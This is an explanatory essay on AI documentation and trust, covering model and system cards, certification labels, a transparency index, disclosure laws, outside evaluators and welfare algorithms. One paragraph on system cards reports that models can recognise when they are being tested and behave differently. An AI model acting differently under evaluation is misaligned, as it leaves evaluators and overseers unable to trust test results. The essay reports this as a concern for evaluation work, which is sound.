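Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, came closer to measuring a decision. AutoML, short for automated machine learning, is software that prepares data, chooses a type of model and tunes it with little human help. The researchers, from IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, studied what data scientists need to see before they trust the resulting models. All the participants were students, though most had some machine learning experience.

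The researchers began by asking four graduate students to try four commercial AutoML tools and think aloud. All four had trouble understanding what the tools were doing. One said, "I have no idea what was done to the data." They then chose two additions that might help: charts of the input data and a diagram of how the software had created new variables from the original ones.

In the main experiment, 20 students reviewed screenshots of IBM's own AutoML tool, which had built four models for deciding whether to approve loans. Each student saw two packets in random order, one with the standard screenshots and one that also included either the charts or the diagram.

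| | Standard packet | Packet with an addition |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the tool (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Students' rating of their own understanding (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Would deploy at least one model | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The effect on willingness to deploy is large, but not clearly good. The models and their accuracy were the same in both packets, so most students were either too cautious at first or too willing afterwards. It is unclear which, because nobody had established whether any of the models was fit to use. Sixteen of the 20 students were prepared to let one of these models approve loans, even though the packets contained no error rates for separate groups of applicants, such as women or Black people.

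The students then ranked 27 cards, each naming a kind of information, by importance for trust. Measures of model performance came first, followed by charts of performance and an account of how the software had prepared the raw data. How the software created new variables came 25th. Yet the diagram of this process seems to have raised trust about as much as the charts of the data, which the students considered much more important. Nine of the ten students who saw the diagram would have deployed a model, compared with seven of the ten who saw the charts. This difference means little with such small groups, but what people say they need in order to trust a system may be a poor predictor of what will make them trust it.

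The ranking is also a poor guide to what people should know. Information on how the software split the data between training and testing came 24th, although any overlap between the two sets would inflate the performance figures that the students ranked first. Drozdal and colleagues note that priorities could change as people gain experience with a tool, and that professionals' priorities may differ from students'.

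### Do labels and certificates work?

A label or certificate condenses documentation so that people can take it in at a glance. The practitioners Fischer and colleagues interviewed liked this, and one said the label helped him "to land on a decision immediately". But many misunderstood the label, so a quick decision wasn't necessarily a better one. The "robustness" score measured how well an image-recognition model copes with deliberately altered images, but one person thought it meant that the model rarely hallucinated. Others couldn't tell how the overall grade combined accuracy, energy use and the other scores.

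Fischer and colleagues also argue that labels can nudge people towards more efficient models, because the interviewees talked more about energy use after seeing the labels. But that may well be because the interviewers asked them how important energy use was. The researchers also acknowledge that the interviewees may have been unusually interested and polite, since the researchers had made the labels themselves and recruited partly through their own networks.

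Many of the practitioners preferred labels issued by a central or independent authority, but nearly half worried that such an authority could be biased, bribed or tricked. One said he would rather test the models himself.

Experiments on whether labels increase trust have had mixed results. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), based on 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people, found that a label increased trust. Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found no such effect for AI certification seals. Results for trust seals in online shops are also mixed. Kim, Ferrin and Rao found no effect in 2008, but a team including Kim and Rao found one in 2016. One proposed explanation is a "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing because people already trust the system enough.

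In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) measured behaviour as well as trust. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an online advisor should invest. One group had a human advisor and the others had an AI called FinBot. Some of those with FinBot learned nothing about its quality, while some read that it was certified by TÜV, a German organisation known for inspecting cars. Others read that it was formally verified, which means that a mathematical proof guarantees some property of its behaviour for every possible input. For example, a proof could guarantee that cautious clients always receive a low-risk portfolio.

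| | No information | Certified | Formally verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| How clearly people felt they understood the advisor (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |

The groups differed significantly only in their feeling of understanding, and Tausch and colleagues did not check whether that feeling was accurate. The differences in investment could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54 for the averages and p = 0.42 for a rank-based test), although the researchers emphasise the higher median investment in the verified advisor and suggest that proofs may influence behaviour without people realising it. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the effect of verification on average investment between a €3,000 decrease and a €12,000 increase. The study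 therefore provides little evidence of a useful effect, though it doesn't rule one out.

The descriptions may also have weakened any effect, because participants with the certified advisor read that certification did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. A bank's marketing would probably omit that warning. The money was imaginary too, so participants had little reason to study the evidence.

People reacted far more strongly to results. At the end, participants learned that their advisor had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years. Trust was much higher after a gain (d = 1.25), although participants read that market conditions were partly responsible. People can understand a profit more easily than a mathematical proof, even if the profit is weaker evidence of the advisor's quality.

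It is also unclear how much a sensible person should have invested. A proof that FinBot respects its clients' wishes doesn't show that it will make money for them, so it might be reasonable to ignore the proof when choosing an amount. Investing more because of it could be a mistake. Houston and Taylor (1999) found a similar misunderstanding among consumers who saw WebTrust, a seal certifying an online shop's business and security practices, and also expected better products.

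### Better emails about AI

The largest experiment on a written decision compared a one-page card with a full report. Bogucka and colleagues designed the card to summarise an AI system's uses, data, risks and benefits. They asked 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public to write emails for or against two supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. Each person used the card for one system and the report for the other.

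The card did better on every measure. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which document each person had used, rated emails written with the card 3.33 out of 5 on average, and those written with the report 2.12. People also finished sooner with the card; compliance experts, for example, took about seven and a half minutes instead of ten. Among the public, 70% preferred the card, as did 58% of the developers and compliance experts.

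This is good evidence that people can find and use information more easily in a short, well-designed document. The ratings measured how well people argued, not whether they reached the right conclusion, so an email recommending face recognition and one opposing it could both score 5. Emails also scored higher for discussing risks and ways to reduce them, which the card sets out side by side, so people could do well by following its layout. Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision, and Bogucka and colleagues accept that it can't replace a full report. Nobody wrote an email without a document, so the experiment can't show how much documentation helps compared with none.

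### An experiment with right and wrong choices

To find out whether documentation improves decisions, researchers could ask people to choose between models, only some of which are suitable. They would first test each model on data like the buyer's, so that they know which choices are right. For example, hospital staff might consider ten X-ray models for a children's ward, five of which work well on children. A random half of the staff would get the models' cards, and the others would get only each model's name and a short description.

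These invented results show why the researchers would have to score both kinds of choice:

| | Suitable models accepted | Unsuitable models rejected | Right choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No card | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Card that only makes people more trusting | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Card that helps people choose | 80% | 70% | 75% |

A trust questionnaire might show the same benefit from both cards. A count of downloads would even make the card that only increases trust look better, because its readers accept 80% of all models, compared with 55% for readers of the more helpful card.

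A third group should receive cards of the same length and appearance but without the facts needed for the choice. If this group also accepts more models, the presence of a card is making people more confident, as may have happened with the students who saw the AutoML diagrams. The researchers could also put each card behind a link, record who opens it, and ask a few factual questions at the end. If the cards failed to help, the records and answers would show whether people hadn't read them, hadn't understood them, or had understood them and chosen badly anyway.

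Such an experiment is feasible. If each person made one choice, researchers would need nearly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 50% to 60%. They would need only about 55 per group to detect a rise to 75%. They could easily recruit that many software developers who choose models from Hugging Face, though hospital buyers would be hard to find in those numbers.

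The result would depend heavily on the cards. Testing a carefully written card with separate results for children would show the most that documentation can help. Few real cards have such results, so the researchers should also test ordinary cards copied from Hugging Face. Another group could spend the same time trying the models on a few of their own scans, and might learn more that way than from any card.

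## How are the largest AI models documented, and for whom?

The companies behind the largest AI models document them in system cards, long reports on a model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. A system card can run to almost 200 pages, while many model cards on Hugging Face are nearly empty. Specialists in AI safety probably get the most out of system cards. A buyer with a particular use in mind may have to search for the relevant result, and anyone who wants to know where the training data came from will learn very little.

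### From two pages to almost two hundred

Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to be one or two pages long, which was enough for a model that only detects smiles. A large language model can write code, answer medical questions and operate other software, and each ability needs its own tests. Its developers also test whether it could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) is more than 40 pages long.

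Companies also have to describe more than the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company released in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, blocks certain requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. A card describing only the model could not show this difference. Companies don't use the terms "model card" and "system card" strictly. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

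The three largest American developers emphasise different things, as a comparison of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows:

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Length | 193 pages | More than 70 pages | More than 90 pages |
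| Main topics | Capabilities (43 pages), alignment (41), model welfare (29) | Monitorability (28 pages), alignment (23) | Misuse (42 pages), loss of control (at least 30) |
| Model training | Less than a page | About a page | About a page |
| Outside testing | UK AI Security Institute and others | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | A section under each misuse risk |

Alignment is how closely a model acts as its developers intend, and monitorability is how well people can detect misbehaviour, for example from the model's written reasoning. Model welfare concerns whether the model might have interests of its own. These topics are mostly for researchers, while the pages on capabilities are more useful to buyers. A hospital could turn to pages 184 and 185 for Opus 5's results on health questions.

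By contrast, Anthropic describes Opus 5's training data in a short passage. The model learned from public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. A datasheet would also cover who appears in the data and whether they consented.

Some of the reasoning behind a system card is in other documents. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and periodically publishes a Risk Report covering all its models. In the Opus 5 card, the company calls the risk of catastrophe from known types of chemical and biological weapons low but not negligible, and refers readers to the Risk Report for the reasons. A card can also go out of date quickly. In July Anthropic assessed overall alignment risk as "very low", but by September 1 it had raised this to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

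Companies have not always published this much. In his post *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads system cards closely, contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages on that earlier model with Google's brief overview of Gemini 3 Pro. He complained that both companies mentioned tests without giving the results.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Someone choosing between these models would want to compare their results. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to fit the most useful facts about each model onto a card the size of a Pokémon card. They collected 22 model cards and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words each, or roughly two hours' reading.

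A small card solves the problem of length, but the evidence is still hard to compare. Companies often run different tests. Even when they use the same benchmark, they may choose different versions or questions, give the model different tools, or let it reason for longer. The best models also score close to the maximum on many familiar benchmarks. If two models get 97% and 98% on a test with 200 questions, the difference is two questions. Harder tests separate the models better, but their scores can't be compared with last year's.

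Results can be hard to compare even within one company. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, tends to favour long answers because they have more chances to earn points. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI began adjusting the scores for length. The adjustment moved GPT-5.1 from the highest score of the five models listed (64.2) to the lowest (50.9), because its answers were by far the longest. The adjustment seems reasonable, but a reader who took one model's score from an older card and another's from this one could easily pick the wrong model.

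The same card shows how much a reported improvement depends on what the company counts. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than the previous model's, but responses contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. For example, if a hypothetical model makes ten claims per answer and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of its answers contain an error. If its successor makes 12 claims per answer, each with a 4% chance of being wrong, the figure is still about 39%. The error rate per claim may matter to a developer improving the model, but a patient reading one answer cares whether anything in it is wrong.

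Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so test results may not predict how they behave in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests, but Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI is losing ground, since the same score should be less reassuring from a model that is better at spotting tests. That is a sensible reason for caution, though a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

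Companies also do not keep to a fixed layout. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the assessment of dangerous capabilities starts on page 71, after nine other sections, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published 11 weeks later, puts it near the front.

Most people will therefore depend on someone else to read system cards for them, as the participants in BritainThinks' study expected to, though even experts can only check what a company has disclosed. Campsie and colleagues admire Mowshowitz's analyses, some as long as books, but see the need for them as a sign of how hard system cards have become to follow.

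### Scoring what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people can use for many tasks or build products on. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, of which 34 concern the resources that went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. One of these, for example, is whether a company discloses the five main sources for each way it acquires data. The other 66 cover the model itself and what happens after its release.

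| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Source of information | Public documents | Reports by the companies | Reports by seven companies, researchers' own searches for six |
| Indicators | Original | Original | Revised, some of them stricter |

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, which the researchers sometimes give as 40. Both the indicators and the companies changed between the two editions, so the fall does not reliably measure a decline in openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the team "raised the bar" for several indicators so that companies would get points only for useful information. The team also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and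 Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, roughly halving the gap with 2024. That comparison is still imperfect because the 2024 average included five companies that the 2025 edition left out.

Some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used to train its main model, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its commitments.

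Companies that wrote their own reports for the Index scored considerably higher. Writing a report gives a company the chance to publish missing facts, as many did in 2024, but companies that agree to write one may also be more open in the first place. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed in 2025, compared with 74% the year before. Anthropic didn't prepare its own report but scored higher than Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all did. The other five companies without their own reports scored between 14 and 32.

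IBM came first with 95, the highest score in any edition. It was the only company to give enough detail for outsiders to recreate its training data, and it lets auditors and others see the data. The next two, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses, which may partly explain their high rankings. Business customers can ask for such facts before they sign a contract, while consumers rarely have that bargaining power.

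The scores measure what a company discloses, not whether its models are safe or whether anyone can use the information. An obscure sentence could earn the same point as a clear one. Even so, ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact, and none of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, which can inflate benchmark scores.

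These scores describe the companies in 2025. Campsie and colleagues note that xAI has since published its first extensive model card, for Grok 4.6, so its score of 14 may no longer be fair.

### Which document for which reader?

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should first work out who a document is for and what those readers have to decide. Investors decide where to put their money, governments how to regulate, and researchers what to study. Benchmark results may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors.

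They borrow a test from financial reporting, where information is "material" if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of a report's main readers. The test is close to the IBM method of asking readers about their decisions, but it also counts obscuring a fact as a failure. By that standard, a company could fail its readers by putting an important weakness on page 109 of a long report.

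The authors have a stake in the argument. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted recommendations on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial and other public reports, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Like Pushkarna and colleagues, they want documents to be comparable even though no single document suits every reader. They do not test whether their approach improves anyone's decisions.

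Applied to the documents that now exist, the argument leads to a division something like this:

| Document | Main readers | A decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Safety researchers, technical buyers | Is the evidence for releasing this model convincing? |
| Risk report on all of a company's models | Regulators, safety researchers | Are the company's safeguards adequate? |
| Report on misuse the company has detected | Governments, security teams, other AI companies | Which attacks should we prepare for? |
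| Transparency Index | Policymakers | What should the law make companies disclose? |
| Financial report | Investors | Should we invest in this company? |
| Summary of training data | Copyright holders, privacy advocates | Did the developer use our work or personal data? |

This table has no obvious place for someone who wants to know whether to believe a chatbot's answer about a medicine. A warning next to the answer would probably help that person more than any of these reports.

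### What people who download a model need to know

Developers who use an open-weight model download it and run it themselves. They need more safety information than customers of a closed service, because no company blocks dangerous requests or watches for misuse. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examines the cards of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these models, 498 had a card, but the paper identifies three kinds of information that developers who use the models often lack.

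Developers often train a new model on the answers of an older one. The new model may pick up the older one's flaws, as well as habits such as which requests it refuses. If the new model's card doesn't name the older model, a downstream developer who hears about a flaw in the older model has no reason to check the new one for it.

To give a model its values, some developers have people judge which answers are better, and others use another AI for this. A company adapting the model for customers in another country may want to know whose judgements shaped it.

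Many model cards contain only a general warning, so developers have no specific failure to reproduce. If a card described how the model failed, for example after several turns of role-play, developers could test their own versions the same way.

People who download a model also need to know what they may do with it. Only 21% of the cards referred to an acceptable use policy, which sets out forbidden uses. Alibaba has such a policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample, but didn't mention it in the models' cards or licences. Most Qwen models come with a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights to use and change them. A developer could read the card and the licence without learning that the policy existed, and it is doubtful whether a court would enforce it.

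The paper proposes a safety card covering these points, along with standard use policies and licences that make the policies binding. These would make the rules clearer, but someone who wants to misuse a downloaded model can ignore all three, and its maker may never find out. The safety card would probably help mainly developers who already want to use the model responsibly, though the researchers have not tested it with any of them.

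### A card written for one decision

In November 2026 OpenAI published a card for a much narrower audience. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a free classifier, software that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even if nobody has identified the image before. OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). OpenAI could therefore write the card for readers whose work it knew. The card has sections on intended uses, building the classifier into a child-safety system, and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026).

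These readers have to decide how confident the classifier must be before it flags an image, and when a person should review it. A lower threshold catches more abuse but gives reviewers more innocent images to check. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, leaving reviewers about 480 fewer innocent images to check.

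The card also gives separate results by estimated age, race and sex, as Mitchell and colleagues recommended in 2018. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out a large gap between racial groups. The classifier's main signal detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. With these separate figures, a team could lower the threshold, have people review more borderline images, or keep a second detection tool running.

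Rodriguez and colleagues are not neutral, since they had already called for model cards in child safety and one of them, Margaret Mitchell, was the first author of the original model card proposal. They acknowledge that the test images may not be representative and that racial categories describe people's appearance crudely. Only OpenAI's classifier has a known racial gap, but makers of similar classifiers don't publish comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether theirs are better or worse.

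Partner organisations' results are harder to use. They don't show where the classifier works best, because each organisation reported a different measure. One reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material, another that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, and a third that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

The original model card format suits this classifier because the classifier does one job and the card's readers have one main decision to make. GPT-6.2 has too many uses for a card like this, but OpenAI could write separate short cards for a few common uses, such as answering patients' questions, and cover the rest in the system card.

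### What the law requires

Laws now require some disclosures whether or not companies want to make them. They serve different readers:

| Main readers | Law | What the developer must do | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright holders, privacy advocates and the public | California's AB 2013 | Publish a high-level summary of the training data | January 2026 |
| Copyright holders, privacy advocates and the public | EU AI Act | Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training data | Already in effect |
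| Regulators, and companies that build on a model | EU AI Act | Document the model for them | Already in effect |
| The public and state officials | California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| The public and state officials | New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
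| Independent auditors | Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo a yearly audit | 2028 |

The Paypers, a financial news site, described the California and New York safety laws in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audits in July 2026. The National Law Review reported, also in July, that an amendment had postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

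Many models are trained with too little computation to fall under the strictest rules. The open-weight paper puts the thresholds for safety disclosures at 10²⁵ training operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. The model that AI21 Labs documented in 2024 took 6 × 10²³ operations to train, about a seventeenth of the EU threshold. Someone who downloads a model of that size can't count on either law to make its developer disclose safety risks.

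The summaries of training data have disappointed some of the people they were meant for. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes California's law, which lists 12 categories of information, including whether the data contain copyrighted or private material. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. An author who reads this still doesn't know whether the company used their book. Companies have good reason to be vague, since copyright holders are suing AI developers and could use a detailed list as evidence. xAI challenged California's law in federal court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. The court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI has appealed.

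Orr's main argument is that even a complete list of the data would not be enough, because it wouldn't show why a company chose that data. AI companies' web crawlers, for example, have to collect some pages before others, and the choice of order can favour older, well-linked pages in English. A regulator investigating bias would want to know about such choices. But a book's author mainly needs to know whether the book is in the data, so a searchable list would be more useful to them than an explanation of the company's reasoning.

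### What outside checks add

Laws that require a company to publish its own account of its model don't guarantee that the account is accurate. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Opus 5 itself. Its staff know the model best and can test early versions, but they may overlook the same problems as the people who built it. The company also decides which results to publish.

Outside testers already contribute to system cards. The GPT-5.5 card includes tests by SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, and US and British government institutes. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model's ability to speed up AI research was in line with existing trends, and the non-profit evaluator METR's finding was consistent with that judgment. Such agreement is stronger evidence if the evaluator was free to publish a different conclusion.

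The terms of outside evaluators' access therefore matter. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

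Evaluators with this kind of access can check things that readers of a system card can't. Suppose a company runs a safety test ten times and publishes only the best result. A reader would see one good score. An outsider who tests the released model might get a worse score but wouldn't know why. An evaluator with inside access could ask for the other nine results. These evaluators can also examine models that the company uses but hasn't released.

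Both arrangements still depend on the company's consent. A company can choose its evaluators and may decline to renew an agreement with one that criticises it. The Illinois audits, by contrast, will be compulsory. How much they reveal will depend on the standard the auditors apply. If they use the company's own safety framework, a company that promises little could pass more easily than one that promises more.

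## Should transparency aim to increase trust?

Much of the work on AI documentation assumes that if developers show a system to be trustworthy, people will trust it. Arnold and colleagues put "increasing trust" in the title of their FactSheets proposal. They compare AI with car brakes and laser eye surgery, which people trust because of testing, safety standards and experience. They argue that AI suppliers had no way to tell customers about similar testing and safety work, and that this was holding back adoption.

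If the goal is appropriate trust, though, honest documentation should sometimes lower trust. Suppose radiologists expect the X-ray model to be right on 90% of scans, and a new card shows that it is right on 95% of adults' scans and 60% of children's. Their trust should rise by five points for adults and fall by 30 for children. If one patient in five is a child, their average expectation falls from 90% to 88%. A hospital that judged the card by average trust would call it a failure, even though the radiologists now know to check the model's answers on children's scans.

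Arnold and colleagues also want FactSheets to stop people using a service for the wrong tasks, so they don't want trust at any price.

There is also a good argument for trying to increase trust. Knowles and Richards (2021) write in *The Sanction of Authority* that trying to earn people's trust forces a company to become more trustworthy. This only works if people can tell which systems are trustworthy. If they can't, a company may find it easier to raise trust by polishing its documents than by improving its model, as the AutoML experiment suggests.

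### Whose trust, in what, and why?

Researchers often disagree about trust in AI because they have different people in mind. In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) sorted 78 texts on the subject by who trusts, what they trust, on what basis, with what goal and to what benefit. They found three broad answers to each question, which makes 243 possible combinations.

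The people who trust may be users, who knowingly work with a system, subjects, whom its decisions affect, or controllers, who build, buy, check or regulate it. They may trust the technology, the organisation behind it, or structures such as laws and courts. A data scientist choosing a model and a person refused a welfare benefit with a model's help differ on almost every point:

| Question | Data scientist choosing a model | Person refused a benefit |
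|---|---|---|
| Who trusts? | A controller, who can reject the model | A subject, who usually can't |
| In what? | Mainly the technology | The welfare office, and the laws and courts that restrain it |
| On what basis? | Evidence she can understand and test | How the office has treated her and people like her |
| With what goal? | To gain enough trust to use a new model | To restore trust after a refusal |
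| To what benefit? | A better choice of model | Security, and confidence that she can get a mistake corrected |

A model card mostly serves the person in the middle column. The person in the right-hand column may need to know why the office refused her, what would have changed the result and who can overturn it. Even a perfect table of error rates wouldn't show whether her own refusal was a mistake.

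Knowles, Richards and Kroeger then applied the same questions to 57 papers from a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Ten of the 23 papers on fairness treated trust as trust in the technology itself. The researchers doubt that this makes sense for subjects, who can seldom judge a system and may not know that it exists. The counts are rough because the researchers often had to infer whose trust a paper was about.

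### When distrust is warranted

Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* that distrust can be a reasonable response to harm. Designers, however, often treat it as a misunderstanding that better information will clear up.

They start from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust is to accept being vulnerable to someone. The same mistake harms some people much more than others. Suppose two applicants both know that a model wrongly rejects 5% of valid claims. One can live on savings during an appeal, and the other will miss the rent. Their beliefs about the model are equally accurate, but the second applicant has much better reason to refuse to depend on it. Lee and See would say that the two have the same trust and face different risks. On either definition, more evidence about accuracy won't remove the second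 applicant's reason for refusing.

Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues argue that welfare offices and police forces have often treated poor people, and Black women in particular, as undeserving. When these institutions adopt AI, they can do the same thing faster and present the results as objective. The researchers call the people treated this way a "digital underclass". They add that others benefit. For example, politicians can show that they are acting against fraud, and better-off people can feel that the system catches only those who deserve it. Members of the underclass therefore have grounds for distrust even if no AI system has harmed them personally.

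They also separate distrust from not relying on something. A person who stops using a broken thermometer isn't making an accusation, but a person who distrusts a welfare algorithm may be making a moral complaint about the people who run it, which better accuracy figures don't address.

One objection is that an institution's past is only partial evidence about its new system. Caseworkers have biases too, and an algorithm might treat claimants better than they did. Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues also call their argument speculative and don't say how common such distrust is.

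Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in the US and UK whether they would prefer a public servant or a faster AI that wrongly rejected more claims. On a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), claimants scored about six points lower than non-claimants in both countries. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the US and by 4.2 in the UK, where the researchers paid for accurate guesses. In a third study, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, but gave accuracy nearly the same weight. Advertising faster welfare decisions may therefore appeal mainly to people who don't claim welfare.

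These differences in hypothetical choices are modest, and past harm may not be their cause. Not all disadvantaged groups distrust AI, either. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, found that women trusted it less than men did, but non-white participants trusted it more than white participants did. People may view AI in general differently from a system that can stop someone's income. Still, a designer can't infer a person's trust from their group.

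### What better documentation could reveal

Some of the harms that Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues describe come from failures to test, which documentation could expose. Rotterdam, which used an algorithm to detect welfare fraud, told reporters it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. A compulsory table of results by group would have forced both to run the test or publish an empty table.

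Amsterdam did far more with Smart Check, an algorithm that used 15 pieces of data to label welfare applications as worth investigating or not. Staff then reviewed the applications. The city tested the algorithm for bias, assessed its effects on privacy and human rights, and described it in a public register. According to Lighthouse Reports, when a reporter asked for the code and documents, the city handed over everything at once. But in a pilot with real applicants, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

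The pilot exposed the problem, but the documents still don't mention it. The Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives September 2023 as the end date. Yet its September 2025 version still lists more equal treatment and better detection as advantages of the algorithm, and says the city will judge the new method after the pilot. Anyone relying on this entry would trust the abandoned system too much.

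Other harms would remain even if every document were complete and correct. Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues cite SyRI, a Dutch system that searched government databases for possible benefit fraud and targeted deprived neighbourhoods. Suppose a poor neighbourhood and a rich one each have 10,000 households, 200 of which claim money they aren't entitled to. A model wrongly flags 3% of honest households in both. Its model card could truthfully report equal error rates. But if officials run it only in the poor neighbourhood, all 294 honest households it flags will be there. A FactSheet could record where officials use the model, which would help a journalist or a court, but the harm comes from their decision to use it there.

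The penalties matter as well. In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities adopted a model to flag childcare benefit applications that were more likely to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes the harsh enforcement policies and sanctions that already applied to the benefit. A more accurate model would have exposed fewer innocent families to them, but a family that had made a small mistake would have been treated just as harshly.

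### Trust in institutions and in relationships

If the harm lies partly in how an institution acts, people need to judge the institution too. In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024) try to say what would make an institution worthy of trust. They want to avoid limiting trustworthiness to beings with full moral agency, which would make talk of trustworthy AI nonsense, and also avoid equating it with reliability, which would make a good hammer trustworthy.

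Purves and colleagues propose to treat AI as part of the institution that uses it. Such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly gives evidence of both. Suppose a claimant misses a deadline because she is in hospital. A competent system records the missed deadline correctly, but in a responsive one, her explanation can also change the outcome. Documentation can supply the public evidence, though it can't make up for a lack of competence or responsiveness. They limit their account to decisions about whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that gives advice.

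Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, describe trust as a moral relationship that people build over time. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become who they are through their relationships with others. They criticise approaches that treat trust as a property developers can certify, including model cards and datasheets. In their view, developers should work with a community for years and record whom they consulted and how those people's values shaped the system. They would still keep technical documents and audits.

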